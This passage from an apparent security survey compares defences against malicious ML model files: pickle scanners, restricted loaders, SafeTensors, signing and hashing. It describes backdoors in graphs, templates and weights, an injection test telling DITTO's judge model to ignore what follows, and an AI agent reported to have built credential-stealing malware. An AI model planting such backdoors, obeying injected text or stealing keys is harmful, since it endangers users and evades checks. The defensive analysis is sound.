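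In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelTracer raised no false alarms on the 252 benign files but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. Many of the malicious models read or wrote files, which ModelTracer did not treat as suspicious. Flagging these actions would catch more attacks, but loading a model normally involves reading files too, so the scanner would have to distinguish expected files from unexpected ones. The detector by Digregorio and colleagues makes this distinction.

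Tracing also covers only what happens during the test. A sandbox set to the wrong time zone would have recorded nothing unusual from Trail of Bits' GPT-2 XL file. Even in the right time zone, the code could change weights already in memory without making a suspicious system call. Tracing runs the malicious code, so a weakness in the sandbox could expose the computer. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run locally.

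### SafePickle and trained classifiers

A classifier can learn the difference between benign and malicious files from examples instead of using a list that somebody wrote. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, describe one that ignores the names of callables and looks only at how often each opcode occurs. For opcode i, the frequency is

fᵢ = (occurrences of opcode i) / (occurrences of all opcodes)

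The harmless pickle of the two regression weights has 12 opcodes, three of which are BINPUT, so the frequency of BINPUT is 0.25. The classifier receives the list of opcode frequencies and learns which combinations are typical of malicious files, without ever running the pickle program.

Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files from Hugging Face, converted each pickle program into readable Python code, and labeled 648 files as benign and 79 as malicious. Their best classifier, a random forest, reached an F1 score of 90.01%. Of the five existing tools they tried, Fickling scored highest, at 62.75%, and ClamAV, a general antivirus program, scored lowest, at 7.23%, because it missed nearly all the malicious files.

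The classifier's published F1 score of 90.01% averages its scores for identifying malicious and benign files, whereas the existing tools' scores cover only malicious files. The classifier's reported rates are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, in which it found 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged four benign ones. By the formula above, its F1 score is about 82% for malicious files and about 98% for benign files. When only malicious files are scored, its lead over Fickling shrinks from 27 points to about 20. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would also lower its detection rate by six percentage points.

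Some of the scores for the older scanners are doubtful too. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file, both in their own collection and in the one from Kellas and colleagues. Kellas and colleagues had counted only 16 false alarms from ModelScan on nearly the same files as in the latter collection. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported as an alarm, which may explain part of the difference.

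In a more demanding test, Ohayon and colleagues applied their classifier to a collection it had not been trained on, the files from Kellas and colleagues. It found 93% of the malicious files but also flagged about 39% of the benign ones. PickleScan did better on both counts, finding 97% and wrongly flagging about 7%. The abstract reports an F1 score of 81.22% for the classifier on these files, ahead of PickleBall's 76.09%, but the classifier's error rates imply a score of only about 59% for malicious files. After training on part of this collection, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the benign files. It seems to work well on files that resemble its training data and much less well on others.

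The classifier's main advantage is that it can handle unusual packaging. It detected all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt from the study by Liu and colleagues, and all five files in a small collection of working malware. These results are encouraging, but less impressive because the classifier also flags two in five benign files from an unfamiliar source. Opcode frequencies are also a weak signal of a single malicious call in a large model, because one call among thousands of steps hardly changes them. Ohayon and colleagues leave attacks that deliberately alter the frequencies to future work. They published their data but not their code, which is proprietary.

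### DITTO and the context of a call

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines how a pickle program uses the callables it imports. It has four steps:

1. DITTO lets the machine learning framework's own loader find the pickle program, so that the scanner reads the same program as the framework.
2. It goes through the opcodes and builds ordinary objects as usual. When an opcode would import or call something outside an allowlist, or change an object outside the model, DITTO records the operation without carrying it out.
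3. It keeps the recorded steps that involve a risky operation, along with any earlier steps they depend on, and discards the rest. On average this shortens the record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads what is left and judges whether it fits the normal rebuilding of a model.

In one malicious file from Hugging Face, the third step cut the record from 258 steps to two. The first of these imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and the second called it with the attacker's text. In a YOLO model, the record showed that `getattr` fetched an ordinary method from the part of the model that detects objects. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged this model, but DITTO correctly judged it benign.

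Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times on their 1,051 files. It never missed a malicious file, and it flagged an average of about seven of the 959 benign files per run. They examined all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning, and in the other 13 the record contained too little information to rule out an attack. Without the third step, which shortens the record, there were 50 false alarms instead of about seven, so shortening the record makes the judgment more accurate and also reduces the computation needed.

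The results depend heavily on the language model that makes the judgment, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were simple, harmless demonstrations, such as running a command to print a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. A company that changes the language model therefore needs to repeat the test.

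An attacker could also put text in the pickle program that tells the language model to ignore what follows. Qin and colleagues tried this, and DITTO still recognized the attack. They call the test preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

Even with no misses among 92 files, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. It could be higher for new kinds of attack, because most known malicious models were found by a scanner. Kellas and colleagues, whose collection supplied most of DITTO's malicious examples, took 82 of their 84 malicious models from two earlier scanning projects. The examples from those projects could not include attacks that neither project could detect.

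Malicious files are also far more common in these tests than on Hugging Face. If one pickle file in 5,000 were malicious, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would raise about 35 false alarms for every malicious file. PickleScan's rate of 28.7% would produce more than 1,400, which is unrealistic for a person to review. Reviewing 35 is feasible, particularly since DITTO shows the steps behind each verdict.

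### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader runs the pickle program but checks every import against an allowlist and stops with an error if an import is not on the list, so it does not need to determine the file's purpose. PyTorch's version, the weights-only mode, permits a small set of mostly PyTorch functions and classes, enough to rebuild tensors and the dictionaries that hold them. PyTorch introduced this mode in version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

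The mode also rejects legitimate models that need other callables. Kellas and colleagues analyzed 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of those analyzed, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a callable that the mode does not permit. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. The files used 36 forbidden callables, many from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

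Users can add callables to the allowlist, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries switch weights-only mode off for them instead. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a model for flair, a text-processing library. The model recognizes names in English text and has more than a million downloads. It needs callables outside the allowlist, so flair's loading function disabled weights-only mode. Hugging Face's scanner also warned about the file. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless only by reading both its pickle program and flair's source code, which few users would do.

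The 15.4% is a share of repositories that have only pickle files, and it counts a repository even if the rejected file is a secondary one, so it overstates the inconvenience for the typical user. But it badly understates the inconvenience for users of flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, because the mode loaded none of the 95 models that Kellas and colleagues tested from those libraries.

### How PickleBall derives a policy

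PickleBall, by the same researchers, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. A legitimate pickle program should import only what it needs to rebuild a particular kind of model, and the library's source code defines that kind of model. PickleBall can therefore generate the list, which Kellas and colleagues call a policy, from that code, without needing the program that trained the model or any model file.

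The analysis starts with the class of the model and keeps a queue of classes to examine. For each class in the queue, it applies one of two rules:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the program to import and call the function that the method returns. It then adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the program to import the class. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

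PickleBall examines each class only once, so the queue eventually empties and the analysis ends. Suppose a library defines a class Model with one attribute, a Tensor, and that Tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights. PickleBall permits the program to import Model and adds Tensor to the queue. It then permits the program to import and call the function for reading weights. The analysis never reaches a function that runs operating-system commands, so loading a file that tries to import one causes an error.

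Each PickleBall policy lists permitted imports and calls separately because importing a class is usually less dangerous than calling a function. The CONCH model needs only three imports and two calls, but its policy permitted 822 imports and 61 calls. The policies allow much more than the models need, though none of the 16 libraries' policies permitted more than 64 calls.

Python programs can give an object attributes that do not appear in its class's source code, so a policy may leave out something that a legitimate model needs. PickleBall then puts a placeholder where the missing object would be and raises an error only if the application tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded successfully this way because the missing objects belonged to leftover training records. On larger test datasets, models with placeholders gave the same results as they did with the ordinary loader.

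Kellas and colleagues tested 252 benign models. PickleBall loaded 201 of them (79.8%) and the weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%), a difference that came from a few libraries.

| Library | Models tested | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
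| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, since some YOLO files refer to a callable by a different name than the library does. Qin and colleagues blame the models' use of customized or potentially harmful callables such as `getattr`. If the problem is mainly naming, better software could fix it, but a policy that allowed `getattr` would also let attackers use it.

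PickleBall and the weights-only mode both blocked all 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 and found it harmless, so each probably blocked 83 attacks and refused one more benign file. This hardly affects the result, because all the files depended on callables that no policy contained.

Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. Loading a model took 2.6% longer on average than with a version of pickle written entirely in Python. Most applications use a faster version written in C, so the slowdown for them would be larger. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their software could analyze them.

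A restricted loader cannot guarantee that the callables it permits are harmless in every combination. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that works within PickleBall's policies, but they do not claim that one is impossible. Ohayon and colleagues add that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who altered the library could get a malicious function onto the list. They are right, but such an attacker could also run code directly through the library. Their claim that PickleBall depends on verified benign models is less convincing, because Kellas and colleagues used such models to test the policies, not to derive them. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report attacks that still get past scanners and, if the victim's Python environment has already been altered, past the weights-only mode.

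### What SafeTensors removes

SafeTensors moves the loading program L out of the file and into the library that reads it. An attacker who edits the file can therefore change the model's numbers but cannot add instructions for the computer to run. A bug in the library could still make an attack possible. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure because it needs very few operations to load a model and has passed independent security audits.

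SafeTensors also avoids the compatibility problems of a restricted loader, because its files contain no callables to approve. But it cannot store arbitrary Python objects as pickle can, which is one reason people still use pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that even new language models with SafeTensors weights sometimes come with a pickle file of training settings.

SafeTensors does not protect against poisoned weights, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect them because they are not code. SafeTensors also does not cover the other files in the repository, some of which can cause code to run.

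### Code named by configuration files

Hugging Face's libraries let publishers include Python files with a model, for architectures that the libraries do not yet support. The model's configuration file names the Python files, and the library downloads and runs them when a user loads the model. If the `trust_remote_code` setting is off, the library should refuse to run code from the repository. In 2026, security companies disclosed flaws in two of these libraries that allowed code to run anyway.

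The first was in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running language models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes how one field in the configuration file could make the library run outside code during an ordinary load, without a warning. The code came in through a feature for loading *kernels*, small programs that run part of a model's calculation efficiently. The trust setting did not stop it, and the format of the weights made no difference because the instruction was in the configuration file.

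According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x if the user had also installed the `kernels` package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security's narrower range is more plausible because Pluto identifies the release that introduced the feature. Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, about six months after the first vulnerable version, and Pluto Security announced the flaw on June 4, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported. The new version blocks the configuration field and, according to SecurityBrief US, asks for the user's explicit consent before loading untrusted external kernels. Pluto Security recommends searching downloaded configuration files for the field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, and treating its presence as a warning sign.

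SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives an estimate of 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions. This figure doesn't measure how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and many installations would not have had the `kernels` package. It also doesn't measure how often anyone used the flaw.

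The other library was Diffusers, which runs models that generate images, video and audio. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Mascellino (2026) reports three high-severity flaws that the security company Zafran found. Diffusers downloaded a model in two stages. It first fetched the configuration file and checked whether that file named any custom code, then fetched the remaining files and loaded the code. An attacker could therefore get past the check with anything that the first stage missed and the second stage used.

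An attacker could do this in several ways. In one, the second stage looked for a file under a default name that the check did not consider. In another, the attacker changed the configuration between the two stages. Zafran measured that interval at about 0.3 seconds, so the attacker would need luck to hit any single victim. But a popular repository gets enough downloads for a brief change to affect some of them. A third flaw had three variants, and in one the library skipped the check for models already on the user's disk.

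Hugging Face fixed the flaws on May 1, 2026, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. This is better than adding a rule for each variant, because the library now checks the same code it is about to run. According to The Hacker News, the developers recommended that users who could not update immediately look through downloaded models for unexpected Python files. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged.

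A malicious repository doesn't even need to contain a model. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog described a Hugging Face account whose uploads it attributed to an AI agent built for hacking (summarized in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The account's first upload was disguised as a version of Llama and tried to run code through a chat template, two malicious pickle files, and Python files named in the configuration. The code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a repository the attacker controlled. It ran first on the agent's own computer, which is how the agent's keys became public.

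PyTorch's weights-only mode would block the two pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers would block the template. Neither protection applies to the Python files. Five hours later, the same account published a second repository that relied on Python files alone. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to analyze, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code could run only if a user turned on `trust_remote_code`.

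Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The case shows a gap in scanning, but JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup advises users to leave the setting off unless they have read the Python files, and to load only the version they read, because the publisher can change the files later.

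## Hashes, signatures and comparison with a trusted copy

Scanners have difficulty identifying malicious files because legitimate models also import functions and contain branches. A defender who has a trusted copy can instead check whether the two files are the same by comparing their digests, which are fixed-length outputs of a cryptographic hash function. Changing any hashed byte changes the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. The comparison does not detect changes to bytes left out of the hash, and a matching file is only as safe as the trusted copy.

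### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A publisher could post a digest next to each file, but an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the digest too. A digital signature solves this problem because only the holder of the publisher's private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works in five steps:

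1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer files.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the whole manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate small file. The model's own files do not change.
4. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the user expects.
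5. It computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Step 4 fails if the user checks only whether the signature is valid. The person who uploaded PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI" could have signed it with a valid key, so the user has to know in advance which identity should have signed the model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on Granite, a language model from IBM. The signed model passed verification, but deleting one configuration file made verification fail with a signature mismatch. According to Red Hat, the publisher signs one manifest instead of each file because, with separate signatures, somebody could combine files signed for different versions, such as new weights with an old template, and each file would still pass.

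A strict check should also reject files that are not in the manifest. In one of the Diffusers flaws, the library loaded a Python file simply because it had a default name, so an attacker might have been able to add such a file without changing anything the publisher had signed.

Publishers can sign models with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service, to avoid managing a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signing, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The log also makes it visible if a rogue insider releases a model in a company's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop such releases, but somebody at the company still has to notice them.

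### Who signs models and who checks the signatures

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses the same format to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

The evidence for Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle has integrated the format, but then describes an experiment with a prototype that automatically signed models at upload under the uploader's identity. Pearcy's *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (2025), a HiddenLayer post from the same month, also says that Google was still prototyping. Neither source shows that Kaggle routinely signs models in 2026.

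A signature protects users only if it is checked, and most loading software does not check it. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares checksums after a download. But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate procedure, in which the user looks up the exact model version, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a verification command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) likewise reported in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models but that recipients still had to enforce signature checks manually.

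One partial exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. The add-on can verify a model's signature before an application starts, but only if an administrator has marked that application. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the downloader of KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, but the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal.

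Checking a model's digest adds little time if the software computes it during the download, so delay is a poor reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's measurements, this method added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards added up to 53%.

Checking the files only once, at startup, also misses changes that another program with access to the same storage could make later. If only the model server restarts, it may reuse those files without a new check. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when somebody uploads or deploys it, and when it becomes an input to another model.

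### Six changes and four ways to check for them

None of the common formats holds all four parts of an artifact, so imagine a format that puts the loading program L, the graph G, the template T and the weights θ in one file. A defender has a trusted copy and records five digests from it:

H(file), H(L), H(G), H(T), H(θ)

The defender can also load the downloaded model and compute H(θ_used), the digest of the weights in memory. The table shows the result each check would give after six changes, each made on its own. These results apply when the constants for an added branch are stored with the graph and the attacker's code does not interfere with the checks.

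| Change | Whole file | Stored tensors only | Each part separately | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weight | Differs | Differs | θ differs | Differs |
| Added call in the loading program that steals a password | Differs | Matches | L differs | Matches |
| Sleepy Pickle with a weight edit | Differs | Matches | L differs | Differs, if the code applied the edit |
| Added branch in the graph | Differs | Matches | G differs | Matches |
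| Added instruction in the template | Differs | Matches | T differs | Matches |
| Bytes appended after the last tensor | Differs | Matches | All four match | Matches |

The whole-file digest detects all six changes but doesn't show which part of the file changed. Separate digests for each part do. If only T differs, the defender can read a few hundred lines of template and ignore several gigabytes of weights. But appended bytes do not belong to any part, so these digests miss a program hidden the way Mir2k hid one on Hugging Face. A defender can detect appended bytes by checking that the parts account for every byte in the file.

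The tensor-only digest catches one change out of six, and a signature that covers only the weights has the same weakness. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack that altered templates and metadata not covered by such a signature. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at inference would have prevented the attack, but the paper notes that open model hubs rarely do this because people there treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

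Checking the weights in memory is a poor way to screen downloads. The defender has to load the file first, which runs any malicious code in it, and that code could tamper with the check. The digest still matches if Sleepy Pickle's code is set to act only in another time zone, or if it replaced one of the model's methods and left the weights alone. Some runtimes convert weights to another number format when loading them, so the reference digest has to come from a clean copy loaded with the same settings. The check is more useful in an investigation, on an isolated computer, when someone already suspects that the model in use differs from the one on disk.

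### Testing two claims about undetectable changes

Trail of Bits wrote that Sleepy Pickle's changes to a model "cannot be detected by a static comparison". The table supports this for the stored tensors, but not for the whole file or the loading program, which contains the added code. Anyone with a digest of the original file could have detected the change without running anything.

The claim is more accurate if the malicious code arrives in a different pickle file, such as a dataset, because every digest of the model's own file would still match. The manifest therefore needs to cover everything the application loads, so that the defender can verify the other file too.

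Schulz and colleagues make a similar claim about ShadowLogic, their backdoor in the computational graph. They say that "traditional model checksums" are ineffective because the attack changes the graph and not the learned parameters. This is true of a checksum of the weights alone, but the attack would change an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file that contains the graph. Elsewhere in the paper they more accurately call such attacks invisible to "weight-based integrity checks", and the remedy they propose, hashing the full graph, is also a checksum.

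Both claims are too broad because each treats a check on the weights as a check on the whole artifact. But the whole-file digest works in this example only because the defender has a trusted copy, which many users do not have.

### Why a trusted copy is hard to find

A developer's signature on the full-precision weights cannot cover a GGUF file that someone else later makes from them. According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were built.

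Comparing two volunteers' files does not help much, because copies of the same model at the same quantization setting are almost never byte-identical. Converting a model to another format or optimizing its graph also changes the bytes. Fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the new version then needs a new signature. A different digest is normal in all these cases, so a user who treats every difference as an attack will reject almost every file.

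A user can still record the digest of the first copy they download and refuse any later copy that differs, which Kliukovkin calls digest pinning. Pinning would have shown a user that Mir2k had replaced the clean templates. But the trojan was already in the first version, so the user would have pinned the digest of a file that contained malware and accepted that file as the trusted copy.

The quantizer could also sign the GGUF file. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* why this is not enough. The signature would show who made the file, but a dishonest quantizer can sign a tampered file. To show that a quantized file comes from the developer's weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same result.

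### Repeating and recording a conversion

Write the quantized file as

Q = q(θ, r, c, m, e)

where θ is the full-precision weights, r the recipe that says how many bits each tensor gets, c the calibration data, m the template and other metadata, and e the environment, meaning the version of the software, the compiler and the type of processor. The calibration data records which weights mattered most when the quantizer ran the model on sample text. A verifier who has all five inputs can compute a new file Q′ and check whether

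H(Q′) = H(Q)

Operating-system developers have shown that the idea can work at scale. Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, produced the same bytes when rebuilt.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable file. None recorded all the inputs that a verifier would need, partly because the format has no field for the build environment, although a publisher could have described it on the model's web page. Nineteen of the 198 named the version of llama.cpp, the software that made the file. If the environment is not counted, the weights and any calibration data were available for 148.

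Liu and Tsai's attempts to rebuild actual files are more informative. They tried four repositories of Qwen models that disclosed their inputs unusually well, but could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type, from the published information alone. They then added the missing compiler setting, which determines whether a multiplication and the following addition are rounded once or twice. For some models, they also had to add the exact recipe for each tensor. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also reproduced both files they tried from a Granite repository, but failed with a file made by an older version of the software.

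These few files came mostly from publishers who disclosed more than usual, so the success rate for GGUF files in general could be much lower. Still, missing records seem to be a bigger obstacle than quantization itself. With one compiler setting, which is not the default in llama.cpp, the output was the same on every platform tested and perplexity rose by only about 0.06%.

The verifier needs an exact match. Liu and Tsai also tried accepting small differences and using a statistical test to find suspicious ones, but an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step without standing out from the normal variation between builds. The test also missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words.

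A signed record of each conversion would save the verifier from guessing the inputs. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a record that contains digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, along with the rounding error in each layer. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards. The March 2026 version was set to expire on October 2.

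The draft would help, but it has several gaps:

- A digest identifies the quantization program but does not tell a verifier how to build an equivalent one on another computer, as Liu and Tsai note.
- The record does not include the calibration data. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce this data by recalculating it, so they recommend that publishers release it and include its digest in the record.
- The signature on the original model covers only its tensors, so it would remain valid if somebody changed the template or the graph.
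- Limits on the rounding error would not stop a small, targeted edit.

Sharif also lists quantization poisoning among the threats that the framework addresses. In the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, however, the quantizer has not been tampered with, and the attacker has already prepared the malicious behavior in the full-precision weights. A record of that conversion would be accurate and an independent verifier would get exactly the same bytes, but the quantized model would still misbehave.

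### Graph hashes that ignore names and order

Two ONNX files can describe the same calculation with different bytes. An export program may give the intermediate results new names, or list two independent nodes in the opposite order. Schulz and colleagues want any change in the connections between nodes or in the order of operators to invalidate the signature. This rule is safe, but harmless reordering would also invalidate the signature.

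A more tolerant hash can identify each node by what it computes. The digest of a node is then

d(node) = H(operator, settings, d(input 1), …, d(input k))

The model's inputs get fixed labels by position, and constants are identified by their values. For the regression y = xa + c, with r as the intermediate result, this gives

d(r) = H(multiply, d(x), d(a))

d(y) = H(add, d(r), d(c))

Renaming r does not affect d(y), because the name never enters the hash. Inserting a branch between the multiplication and the addition changes d(y), because the addition then has a different input. Every change upstream of the output reaches the final digest in this way.

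With this method, an attacker could still hide a change in the smaller graphs inside If nodes unless the hash includes them. The hash would also miss any operation whose result never reaches the output. Such operations are usually harmless in ONNX, but one in a TensorFlow graph could write a file, so the hash has to cover them separately.

Comparing digests also fails when an optimizer has changed the graph's operators. An optimizer may merge the multiplication and the addition into a single operator, which changes d(y) even though y stays the same. The defender can run the same optimizer on the trusted graph and compare the results if they know which optimizer and settings the publisher used. Schulz and colleagues hope for tools that can prove two graphs equivalent, but this is much harder than comparing digests.

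### Registries of known graphs and templates

Schulz and colleagues also propose a public registry of graph digests for trusted releases, so that a company could look up the graph it has downloaded. The registry would need an entry for each official version of a model, including optimized ones. It would work best for widely used models whose publishers export the graphs themselves.

Templates are a more promising case because there are few of them. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, or one for about every 575 GGUF files. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks, and starting with the most common ones would cover many files quickly. Nobody has vouched for these templates, however, so the count is not a registry. It has also grown from Fogel's January count of about 2,600, so if the two counts used the same method, about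 500 new templates appeared in three months.

A user can already do the comparison for a single model. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the one in the developer's official repository. An added condition would show up as extra lines. But the tool would also flag the legitimate changes that companies make to templates.

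A registry could reduce the false alarms by including reviewed customized templates. Reviewers could then concentrate on unknown templates, starting with those that combine three features Fogel and colleagues consider typical of a backdoor: a loop over the messages, a test for particular words from the user, and a system instruction that depends on the test. They say this rule would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation. Two files are a very small test, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rule could disguise the logic. The PowerShell instruction in Mir2k's templates had no trigger, so it might also have escaped the rule. Checking for an exact match with a reviewed template avoids this problem.

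### Building the file from trusted parts

A user who cannot verify somebody else's conversion can convert the model themselves. For a GGUF model, this means downloading the developer's SafeTensors weights and template, checking the signature if there is one, and quantizing the model with a trusted copy of the software. The new file contains no loading program and no bytes appended by a third party. For an ONNX model, the user can export a new graph from trusted source code.

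This avoids the problem of matching bytes, because the user no longer needs the third party's file. It takes time, disk space and enough memory to handle the full-precision model, and these requirements are often why people downloaded a smaller version. A less demanding compromise is to keep the volunteer's quantized tensors and replace only the template with the developer's. That removes a template backdoor, but the user still relies on the volunteer for the weights.

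Rebuilding also preserves any poison in the developer's own weights.

### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that whoever controls a certain key or account signed these files and that the files have not changed since, but not that they are safe. Pearcy gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose signed updates carried malicious code for months. The valid signature made customers more likely to trust the updates. Pearcy concludes that companies need both signing and scanning. HiddenLayer sells a scanner, but the example supports this conclusion.

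How much a signature covers depends on when the publisher signs. Sigstore recommends signing in the training pipeline, as soon as the model is finished. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would not reveal a change made between training and signing. If a hub signs at upload, the signature can reveal only later changes. An uploader could tamper with a model first and still receive a valid signature, so OpenSSF overstates the protection when it says of the Kaggle experiment that users know their download has not been "tampered with or misattributed".

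A signature on the finished model does not reveal poisoned training data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* notes that there is no efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to the data it was trained on. Sharif's draft would have developers sign a digest of the whole training set, which would let an auditor confirm that a particular document was in it. That could help trace an attack after someone discovers it, but the developer could not use the digest to find which 250 documents out of several million were poisoned.

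Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Checking provenance first makes sense because a behavioral test provides little evidence about a file that somebody may have swapped since the test. The same article describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model revealed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Comparing its weights with Alibaba's would show that somebody had changed them, but not whether the change was malicious, since the weights of an honest fine-tune would also differ from the original.
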